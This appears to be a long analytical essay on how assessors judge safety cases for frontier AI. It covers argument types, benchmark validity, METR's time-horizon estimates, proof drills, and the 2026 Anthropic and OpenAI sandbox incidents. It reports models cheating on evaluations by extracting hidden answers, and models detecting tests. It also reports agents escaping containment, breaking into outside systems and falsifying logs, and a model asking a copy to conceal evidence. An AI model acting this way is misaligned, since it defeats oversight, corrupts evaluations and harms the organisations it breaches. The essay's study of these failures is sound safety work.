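Early work on safety cases for advanced AI dealt mostly with the kinds of argument a developer could make. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) begins with the simplest, that a system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe. It then considers arguments that strong controls would contain a capable system, or that the system could be trusted despite its abilities. In August 2024 the British government's AI Safety Institute (AISI) thought capability tests were enough for severe risks such as irreversible loss of human control,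 because existing models lacked the necessary abilities.

Developers of the most capable models now rely much more on controls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment (the model's own tendency to behave as intended) to prevent harm during research. The company relies heavily on sandboxes (closed computing environments) and monitoring. An argument based on controls is harder to judge than an inability argument because the assessor has to know whether the safeguards would hold against a model that might work around them.

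*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* tries to give such arguments a common vocabulary. It sorts evidence into seven families, which can overlap: empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal, operational and model-based. For example, a refusal test would be empirical evidence, and a finding about a model's inner workings would be mechanistic. No family is named for process evidence, which is one of five categories in DO-178C, so a reviewer used to aviation might wonder where to put the record of an approval meeting.

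The paper also separates types of argument, which probably helps an assessor more. In a comparative argument, the developer claims that an AI system is no worse than whatever it replaces. The paper's case study is a system for evaluating bids for government contracts. There is no answer key for the best bid, so a developer might compare the system with a panel of officials. But nobody ever certified the panel, and a system that is no worse could still make the same mistakes faster. An assessor who knows that the argument is comparative can see the need to examine the baseline as carefully as the system.

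### OpenAI's proposal for frontier training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Days earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models because an agent had bypassed its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The company wants this documentation to eventually become a full safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

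The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for alignment, containment and monitoring. Developers would review training data, attack their own sandboxes using versions of the model still in training, and store agents' transcripts where nobody can edit them. They would also track whether a model recognises tests, and set thresholds that block further progress. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and do not cover deployment inside or outside the company.

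Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. OpenAI includes a "pre-mortem", in which staff imagine that the run has gone wrong and work out how. The exercise is a sensible guard against the Nimrod attitude, although everyone taking part works for a company that wants the run to go ahead.

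In the newsletter post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi called the guidelines a good list and far better than current practice. But he didn't think following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worried about relying on a list of known risks. He also wanted an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even when something stopped it. Both criticisms seem right from an engineer's perspective. A list of safeguards is like the three bullet points in the database example, and the company still has to explain why the safeguards won't fail together.

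OpenAI's safety layers could well fail together. In its November account, the company says that if one layer fails, the others help prevent harm, and that monitoring works better when a model writes out its intention to cheat. But a model misaligned enough to attack its sandbox may also keep its intentions out of its written reasoning, in which case the alignment and monitoring layers fail at the same time. OpenAI looks for evidence against its containment by having its strongest models try to escape. Its argument also needs a similar search for models that misbehave without the monitor detecting it.

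Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims that Apollo Research, among the outside assessors who arrived in November, agreed to assess: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third claim depends on the fourth. Finding no attempts in internal logs is weak evidence if the monitors would have missed them, so Apollo could confirm that the logs contain no recorded attempts and still have to reject the third claim.

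*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI also requires every research job in which a model acts as an agent to link to an approved safety case, and that its Control Room system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The link shows that an approved document exists, but someone still has to judge whether its argument is sound, and the field has no agreed rule for this. Whether 35 seconds is fast enough, for example, depends on what the agent could do in that time, and one approver might accept an estimate that another would send back.

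*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), written by specialists in safety assurance and law, describes the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as still at an early stage. There is more agreement on what assessors should cover. Owotogbe and colleagues asked 128 practitioners about 43 requirements for auditing robustness and found strong support for 41, but nobody has yet tested whether the requirements lead to better verdicts in real audits.

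There is no common rule for when a safety case expires. One possible template is DO-330, the standard for tools used to build and check aircraft software. If a tool's operating environment changes, its qualification lapses unless the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent. Applied to AI, this rule would put many safety cases in doubt every few weeks, because a company that builds on someone else's model may not know when the supplier has changed it.

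On 1 December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported another OpenAI proposal, which would require companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI suggested criteria focused on whether people can monitor the model. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its published figures come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI also left open who would enforce the limits.

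## How measurement researchers judge a record

Before considering whether a score is high, measurement researchers ask whether the test measures the property the claim is about, and how much the score might change if someone reran the test or set it up slightly differently.

The best argument for this order is that later checks rarely catch a measurement error. If the test requests were nothing like an attacker's, the refusal rate doesn't show how often the model would refuse an attacker. An auditor can still trace that rate to the original log and confirm every digit, and a safety engineer can still build a coherent argument on it, without noticing the problem.

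Ignoring uncertainty can mislead people just as badly. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, could complete programming tasks that take a person about 12 hours. That was twice the estimate for the previous leader, released two months earlier, so progress seemed to have accelerated sharply. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so nobody could tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

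### Construct validity and external validity

Construct validity (whether a test measures what people say it measures) is harder to establish for some properties than others. Stanford HAI distinguishes properties a test can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, from abstract ones (constructs), such as intelligence. Getting nearly every sum right is good evidence that a model can serve as a calculator but poor evidence that it is intelligent.

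Many safety claims are about constructs, such as fairness or honesty. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, includes questions in which a tester can swap one demographic group for another. A fair model should give the same answer either way. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) found that such swaps did not change the score of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. But the model had answered only 34% of the original three-option questions correctly, about what it would get by guessing, so the unchanged score could reflect a failure to understand the questions rather than fairness.

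External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test. METR's programming tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check, but Lee notes that people at work often have to deal with colleagues, changing goals and disagreement about whether they did the job well. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones: no other agents are involved, few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and few are punishing. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

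A model that can't do the tidy version of a job is unlikely to manage the messy one. But success on the tidy version isn't enough to show that a model can do the messy one without other evidence, such as data from real use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed on their own 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data of this kind to argue that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research.

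### Elicitation

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's full ability. It matters most for claims that a model *cannot* do something dangerous, because a failed test shows only that the model didn't do it under those conditions.

Trivial details of a test's setup can affect its result. El Filali and Bedar (2026) explain in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that a model trained on conversations in one format may fail badly when a tester sends plain text instead. Even the spacing between words can matter. An agent's instructions might omit the location of a file that the grading software requires the agent to find, so the test partly measures luck.

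Suppose evaluators spend an afternoon on a model and it solves 10% of a set of hacking problems. After two more weeks, with better tools and instructions, it solves 45%. The first score badly understated what the model can do, and the second may too if it was still rising when the evaluators ran out of time. An assessor who wants to know what the model can't do should ask how long the evaluators tried, what tools they gave it and whether their last few improvements still raised the score.

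Developers usually know best how to get good work out of their own models. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied the model's raw written reasoning, a "railfree" version of the model and a guide to setting up Codex, its software for running coding agents. Without this help, an outsider could have tested the model honestly and still underestimated it.

### Preregistration and reproducibility

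Researchers preregister a study by recording, before they see the results, what they will measure and how they will analyse it. Auditors similarly fix their criteria in advance, but preregistration also covers choices that those criteria might leave open, such as which runs to exclude.

Li and colleagues give a good example, partly because their plan went wrong. In April 2026 they registered a measure called the "Construct Sensitivity Ratio" and planned to have people check whether it deserved the name. They later dropped the check and, as the plan specified for that case, renamed the measure the "Contrast Selectivity Ratio" and withdrew any claim that depended on the check. Without the registered plan, readers would have had no easy way to tell that a check was missing.

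A result is reproducible if other people can get it by following the same method. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data alongside *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a critic can recalculate the estimates and try different assumptions. Repeating the underlying tests is harder, because an outsider may not have the same version of the model or the same access to it. A reproducible result can also be wrong, because repeating a flawed method repeats its errors.

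### One model, three time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that a model completes half the time. (It isn't the length of time the model can run, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.) METR times people on a set of tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. A simple way to write the curve is

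$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

where $p(t)$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person $t$ hours, $h$ is the time horizon and $b$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is exactly one half.

Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar and that the measure doesn't address reliability. If the curve's $b$ is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% success reaches 80% success only on tasks that take a person 3 hours or less. Someone who wants to give a model important work should look at the 80% figure or a stricter one. A 50% success rate may be enough to support a claim that a model is dangerous, because an attacker can often try again.

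A good estimate of a model's time horizon needs some tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually fails. The version of the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. Once a model can do many of those, a handful of results determine the estimate.

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol with this suite, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual agent software. By METR's definition, a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test or breaks the rules of the task to get a better score. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to expose information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

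METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The gap is so wide partly because the curve magnifies differences in success rate on the longest tasks. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks that take a person 12 hours. It completes 8 honestly, fails 4 and cheats on the other 8. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the cheating attempts are left out, and 80% if they count as success. With $b$ at 1, those rates correspond to horizons of 8, 24 and 48 hours, so doubling the success rate from 40% to 80% makes the horizon six times as long.

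Each method has a flaw. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can underestimate its ability. Counting it as a success treats skill at finding holes in a test as skill at programming. Leaving it out can bias the sample, because a model may cheat mostly on tasks it finds hard, in which case the remaining attempts are unusually easy for it. METR also lost all its data on several of the most informative long tasks by leaving attempts out, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

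METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The 270-hour figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The lowest figure comes from METR's standard method, but it depends heavily on which attempts METR detected and counted as cheating. The confidence intervals cover only random variation within each method, so they can't be used to decide which method is right. METR adds that the instructions and software it used can affect how often a model cheats, so another careful team might have recorded a different rate. Fixing the scoring rule in advance prevents an evaluator from picking a convenient number, but the rule could still be wrong.

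On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

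The longer tasks should help with the shortage at the top of the scale, and the open-ended ones partly answer critics like Witkin. But a computer can't easily grade an evaluation design. If people have to grade it, METR needs to know how often two graders would agree, because disagreement between them adds uncertainty to the result. Longer tasks also don't settle what to do with a model that cheats on them.

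### Errors in benchmarks and in audits of benchmarks

El Filali and Bedar praise SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark, because it consists of real problems that developers reported on GitHub. Programmers fix bugs every day, so success should have some practical value. But realistic problems can still be graded unfairly. Suppose a benchmark has 100 bugs, and for 10 of them the automatic tests reject every repair except the original programmer's. A programmer who correctly fixed all 100 bugs in their own way would score about 90. If a model scored 98, the most likely explanation might be that it had seen the original repairs during training.

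Researchers therefore audit benchmarks. One common method is to edit the questions and watch the score. A change of wording or format should make little difference, while a change of meaning should often make a large one. Li and colleagues examined what can go wrong in these audits by recording the failures in their own. They tested two small open models on five safety benchmarks, with 200 questions from each, which gave them ten combinations of model and benchmark. Their main measure was

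$$\text{CSR} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{meaning}}}{\max(\Delta_{\text{format}},\ \Delta_{\text{wording}},\ 0.01)}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the average size of the change in score after that kind of edit. The 0.01 prevents division by zero. A ratio well above 1 means that the score responds more to meaning than to presentation.

Several bugs produced believable numbers. One edit was supposed to change the labels on the answer options, but for two of the benchmarks the edited labels never reached the model. The score would stay the same, which a reader could easily mistake for robustness. On CrowS-Pairs, a test for stereotypes, the software had marked the stereotypical sentence in each pair as the correct answer, so one model's apparently excellent score of 99% meant that it almost always preferred the stereotype.

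Li and colleagues introduced another bug while repairing an earlier one. To decide whether a model classified a sentence as toxic, their software compared the probabilities of two possible answers. The software had access only to the model's 50 most likely next words, and on most questions neither answer was among them, so it defaulted to the same answer every time. Changing the wording or format did not move the score at all. Changing the meaning moved it by 0.2, but only because the correct answer changed. Put into the formula, these figures give a ratio of 20, which looks like an excellent result even though the score mostly did not depend on the model's output. The researchers found the bug only when they looked at the individual probabilities.

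Li and colleagues propose six checks that a result must pass to count as confirmatory. For example, the model must do clearly better than guessing on the original questions, and changes of wording or format must move the score by at least 0.02. The second of these checks would have stopped the false 20. None of the ten results qualified. Three were ineligible because the method didn't suit the benchmark, three relied on unvalidated scoring methods, and two failed a numerical check. The remaining two, both on the benchmark TruthfulQA, had ratios of 13.0 and 8.3. They passed every check in operation, but Li and colleagues still called them exploratory.

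The zero is less damning than it sounds, because two of the six checks existed only as proposals and no result could have passed all six. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the outcome isn't a verdict on the benchmarks. The experiment was run once, on two small models, so it can't show how common such bugs are elsewhere. But the bugs were real, and their symptoms looked like ordinary findings. An assessor who receives only the final table from a benchmark audit has little chance of spotting them, which is why Li and colleagues want auditors to publish a history of every bug along with the results.

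### When a model knows it is being tested

A model may detect that it is being tested, for example because the company in the scenario has an implausible name, the files are too tidy, or the task contains an obvious temptation to misbehave. It could then behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Detecting the test doesn't prove that the result is wrong, since the model might have behaved the same way anyway, but a good result might then be due to the model detecting the test.

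Suppose an assessor thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe model always passes a test, and an unsafe one passes 10% of the time when it doesn't recognise the test. If an unsafe model never recognises the test, a pass raises the probability that the model is safe from 50% to 91%. If an unsafe model recognises the test 80% of the time and always behaves well when it does, it passes 82% of the time ($0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.1$), and a pass raises the probability only to 55%.

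More tests help if the model's chance of recognising each one is independent. Ten passes in a row would then bring the probability to about 88%. But tests from one team often share software and style. If the model recognises either all ten or none, ten passes bring the probability to only 56%, hardly better than one pass would. Variety therefore matters more than the number of tests. Evaluators also need a way to find out whether the model recognised the test. Transluce's August experiment suggests that reading the model's reasoning helps less with this than it used to.

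METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment, and OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught this, because it suggested OpenAI would also catch something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

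A drop in misbehaviour has at least two possible causes, better training or better concealment, and test results look the same in both cases. This is why bad behaviour reassures METR and good behaviour alarms it. Other evidence could tell the two causes apart, but METR thinks evaluators need deep access to the company's internal systems to get it, and that ordinary tests before release can't provide that access.

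### Whether any verdict survives

A manager who has to approve a release on Friday could reasonably lose patience with METR for producing three figures and endorsing none of them, and with Li and colleagues for running ten comparisons and confirming nothing. If researchers reject every imperfect measurement, the manager will decide anyway, perhaps on the basis of a worse one. At a company that releases models unless somebody objects, declining to give a verdict has much the same effect as approval.

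Measurement researchers can reply that weak evidence may still support a narrower claim. METR's report on an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, estimated the model's time horizon at between 75 and 350 minutes. METR still judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement with respect to two dangers, the automation of AI research and "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and operates outside human control. The width of the time-horizon interval does not matter if the verdict would be the same at both ends. METR forecast these dangers only six months ahead, assumed no sudden break in the trend, and did not assess the model's alignment.

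METR did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. The time horizon couldn't support this conclusion, so METR relied on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is plausible, but OpenAI supplied the scores for its own model, and a past trend is poor evidence against a sudden jump.

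Even the disputed figures may be useful for some decisions. The lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol has an interval that starts at 5 hours, and the other scoring methods give higher estimates. If a company had promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 4 hours on these tasks, it would have good reason to apply them. It couldn't use the same figures to justify omitting a safeguard meant for models with horizons above 100 hours, because that decision needs a reliable upper limit, which METR didn't have.

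## How incident investigators and security testers judge a record

Incident investigators and security testers learn to distrust descriptions. When they read that a control exists, they want to know when it was last needed and what happened.

Incident investigators and security testers have good reason to put behaviour first, because a written procedure is only a prediction of what will happen. Suppose a company plans to have its on-call engineer shut down any misbehaving agent within five minutes. The plan has an owner, two signatures and a review date. When the company tests it one night, the engineer doesn't have permission to stop jobs that another team started, and finding someone who does takes 50 minutes. Nobody lied in the file, and it would have passed a document review the day before, even though the engineer could not have shut down every misbehaving agent within five minutes.

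A single unauthorised connection refutes a claim such as "agents in this environment cannot reach the internet", however many signed approvals support it. A procedure can also cover only the failures its writers imagine, and an intruder or a persistent AI agent may try something else.

Investigators still need the documents. Without a record of how the company meant a control to work, they can't always tell a failure from a design choice.

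### What each kind of operational evidence can show

Monitoring logs are the easiest operational evidence to collect. For the isolation claim, a log of outgoing connections shows only what passed through the points where someone installed a recorder. An empty log could mean that nothing got out, or that something left by another route. If the log does contain entries, someone has to read them before they are useful as evidence.

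An incident proves that a failure is possible and often shows how it happened, but it doesn't show how common the failure is. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) compare incident reports to medical case reports, which can alert doctors to a side effect but don't show how many patients will get it. To learn that, doctors need something like monitoring of the drug after it goes on sale. Schwartz and Waters want large trials that track what people do with AI systems, and they are promoting a forum that would run them.

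A near miss is an event in which some safeguards failed and something else, perhaps luck, prevented the harm. Near misses are valuable because they happen more often than disasters and do less harm. They are also easy to misread. If an agent gets past two safeguards and a third stops it, one manager might conclude that the system worked, and another that two of its three safeguards failed.

Drills test people as well as machines. They can reveal missing permissions, wrong phone numbers and two teams that each thought the other was in charge. But the organisers choose the emergency, and staff will probably respond faster if they know when the drill is coming.

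In an adversarial test, testers try to defeat a safeguard. A successful attack shows that the safeguard can fail, but an unsuccessful one shows only that these testers couldn't defeat it with the time and access they had. Similarly, a model that fails a capability test may still have the capability if elicitation was weak.

### Proof drills

A drill can also test the record. In The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, the technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas proposes that organisations practise reconstructing one real decision on request. In his example, a firm uses AI to sort customer complaints, and a reviewer asks why the firm gave a particular safety complaint low priority. The firm can produce an ethics statement and a governance chart, but not the record that connects the complaint, the AI's output, any human review and the final decision.

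In a proof drill, staff from several teams have a limited time to assemble a small file on one recent case. Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work. The file has to contain:

- a timestamped trail of the input, the output, the action taken and any human edits
- the system in force at the time, including the model version, its instructions, its important settings and the approvals for major changes
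- the main information that shaped the outcome, with its origin, so that a reviewer can verify it
- the person responsible, the checks they made, monitoring data for the period and the reasons for any later changes

An independent reviewer must be able to follow the case from beginning to end. Bouzoukas treats a failure as a gap in the company's controls that someone has to fix before the company repeats the drill, not as proof of wrongdoing.

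The proposed test takes little effort and checks something that a policy review can't. Its result depends heavily on who picks the case, because a company that chooses its own can prepare a good one. It would be better for the reviewer to pick one at random. Even then, a company that passes has shown only that it can explain a decision, which may still have been unsafe. For example, a firm could produce a complete file in an hour, and that file could show that nobody had read the complaint.

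### Anthropic's search of its own tests

In the summer of 2026, two developers found that test environments they had believed to be closed were open. One of them, Anthropic, disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations while attempting simulated hacking exercises.

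Anthropic told the model in its instructions that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines, which belonged to an outside evaluation partner called Irregular, had a live connection. The two companies had misunderstood each other, and neither had noticed. A reviewer who read the instructions would have found a clear statement that the environment was isolated, but the instructions did not control whether the machines were connected.

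Anthropic started searching its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and identified all three cases by the next day. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real system. The earliest incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's files for up to three months before people looked for it. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every internet path beforehand, or monitoring the logs in real time, would have helped.

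The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected this early but then concluded that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model, the newest of the three, stopped. Anthropic finds this pattern somewhat encouraging but says it didn't run a controlled comparison. The models faced different scenarios, and only one scenario involved the newest model, so the trend is weak evidence for an assessor.

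Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is fair for the open connection, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which worked out in all four of its runs that the target was real and continued each time.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI ran its agents in separate virtual computers, controlled their network access and let them install software through an internal package service instead of the open internet. It also intended most of the agents to have no contact with each other. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes how this design failed over ten weeks.

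| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet and left messages for each other through the package service | An internal team noticed some of both |
| 27 June | Probed the internal network | Responders traced an alert to a hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package service, having already gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked credentials and blocked the known routes |
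| 8 July | Got out by a new route, one day after the evaluations resumed | No one at OpenAI connected this to a wider problem |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to stop the evaluations and discover its link to the intrusion |

By 6 July, OpenAI had closed a hole in the package service, but its agents still looked for other routes and shared them, and they found another within two days. OpenAI's file on the service would have impressed many auditors on 6 July, because monitoring had raised an alert, responders had investigated, engineers had fixed the hole, and the company had told the software's maker. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July incident didn't know about the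 message board or understand its significance, although a team had seen messages between agents in May.

Security practitioners tended to read this record as a failure to respond. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasised gaps in monitoring and governance, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI's technical report instead describes an "outlier scenario" that depended on a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Even if the combination was rare, the individual conditions were common. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May. An investigator would worry about any system in which three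 common conditions can together cause a disaster.

OpenAI also invited three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, who worked at the company for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

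OpenAI's technical report says that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce the required answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. Even if a developer hid every answer key, agents could therefore still have a reason to attack the scoring system.

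In about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, an agent had also successfully falsified part of the record of its own actions, though all the examples the investigators saw were small. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, agents altered some logs they could reach, but the investigators didn't see them successfully edit the source of the transcripts. A suspect in a criminal investigation shouldn't keep the evidence, and the same rule now seems sensible for AI agents.

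Nearly all the transcripts examined for the outside report came from 7 July or later, and some activity was missing from the data. There was so much material that the investigators relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned fixes. An assessor can cite the report as evidence of what the agents under investigation did that week, but not as evidence that it couldn't happen again.

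OpenAI offers some evidence of its own for that claim. It replayed recorded runs through the automatic reviewer used in its products, which flagged many of the dangerous actions. It also built a new test of how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold under the settings used in ChatGPT. These results are better than an assurance alone, but a flag only helps if somebody acts on it. On 27 June, staff had an alert, traced it correctly and let the run continue.

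OpenAI's technical report concludes that establishing a security guarantee once is not enough, because systems change and small changes combine. It recommends using AI agents to keep trying to break each guarantee. An assessor should therefore ask when the last attempt was made and whether anything has changed since. OpenAI had also begun turning incidents into evaluations after an earlier long-running model misbehaved in internal use, so that later tests would be more like real deployment.

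### Real work and test scores

Operational evidence includes ordinary work as well as accidents. In November, Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* used figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue against extrapolating from METR's chart. He calculates that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's time horizons are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

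Naam points to how tidy the test tasks are. METR (2026) had already warned in January that time horizons don't apply to every set of tasks, because it had found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a computer screen than for software and research.

But part of the gap comes from measuring human time differently. METR bases its task lengths on the time a generally skilled programmer would take, whereas OpenAI's researchers are specialists. Naam notes that a specialist in the field might be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, the remaining gaps would be factors of about 4 for Google and 3 for OpenAI, which are much smaller but still serious forecasting errors.

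OpenAI interprets its agents' results more favourably. Their success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, to 46%, and their rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) highlights the company's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate.

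A change in the mix of tasks can have a large effect on the overall success rate. Suppose agents consistently complete 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. In March, researchers delegate 20 monitoring tasks and 80 coding tasks, and the agents complete about 36% of them. In October, they delegate 60 monitoring tasks and 40 coding tasks, and the agents complete about 57%, although the agents haven't improved. The bias can also go the other way. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that researchers were giving agents longer and more complex tasks, which could hide a real improvement.

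Real-use data has its own validity problem because a company's researchers choose their own tasks from day to day, whereas METR gives every model the same ones. Naam's figures are good evidence against treating a test score as a forecast of everyday productivity, but they don't show how fast the underlying ability is growing.

Failures at ordinary tasks are weak evidence that a model is too limited to be dangerous. In the same year that agents at OpenAI were failing at plenty of ordinary research tasks, hundreds of them, mostly running an unreleased model, broke into another company. Security testers care about what a thousand persistent agents can do if only a few of them have to succeed, rather than how often one agent finishes its job, which is what matters to an employer.

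### Objections to putting behaviour first

The public record of incidents is incomplete and grows haphazardly, as the summer's events show. OpenAI discovered its part in the breach after Hugging Face had disclosed an intrusion, and Anthropic searched its files because of OpenAI's announcement. Two of Anthropic's three victims had noticed nothing, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. The entry in the OECD's public database of AI incidents, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated 1 September, months after the first case.

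If assessors only counted incidents, they would punish the companies that looked hardest and published most. Wijk and colleagues admit that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders affected some drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. Defenders of operational evidence can reply that an assessor should judge the search as well as the count. A report of no incidents is stronger evidence when it comes from a company that reviewed 141,006 runs and can explain what its method would have missed. In *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, Lowenstein Sandler concludes that the two disclosures don't establish an industry pattern but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

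Critics also object that a log contains only what somebody arranged to record. Nothing fully solves this, but separate records help. Investigators linked the two companies' cases partly because credentials that OpenAI found in its agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. A single faulty log would have been much less likely to mislead both companies. A tester can also deliberately make a harmless connection that the rules forbid and check whether it appears in the log.

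Nobody should wait for a model to help make a biological weapon before deciding that its safeguards are inadequate. Near misses, drills and adversarial tests can supply evidence earlier, which mostly solves this problem, but testing carries its own risks. Both of the summer's cases began as safety tests, which the developers ran with some safeguards switched off to measure what the models could do. Anthropic now says that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system in which its models run.

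Even an assessor who prefers to judge by observed behaviour has to rely on substitutes for the worst outcomes. For example, a company can plant a harmless agent that breaks a rule and time how long its staff take to stop it. But this drill provides little evidence about how staff would handle an agent that is trying not to be noticed.

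## Whether complete procedures lead to safer outcomes

Assessors often check whether a developer followed its procedures because they don't want to wait for the worst accidents to find out how good its safeguards are. This makes sense only if organisations that follow procedures have fewer accidents. Researchers have studied the question in factories, hospitals and hiring, but there don't seem to be comparable studies of frontier AI developers.

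Procedural completeness is how fully an organisation has carried out and documented the required steps. It might improve safety because the steps prevent accidents. It might only indicate safety, because careful organisations tend both to finish their paperwork and to avoid accidents. Or it might be unrelated to safety. An indicator is enough to help an assessor decide how far to trust a developer, but a government that makes the steps compulsory will improve safety only if the steps themselves prevent accidents.

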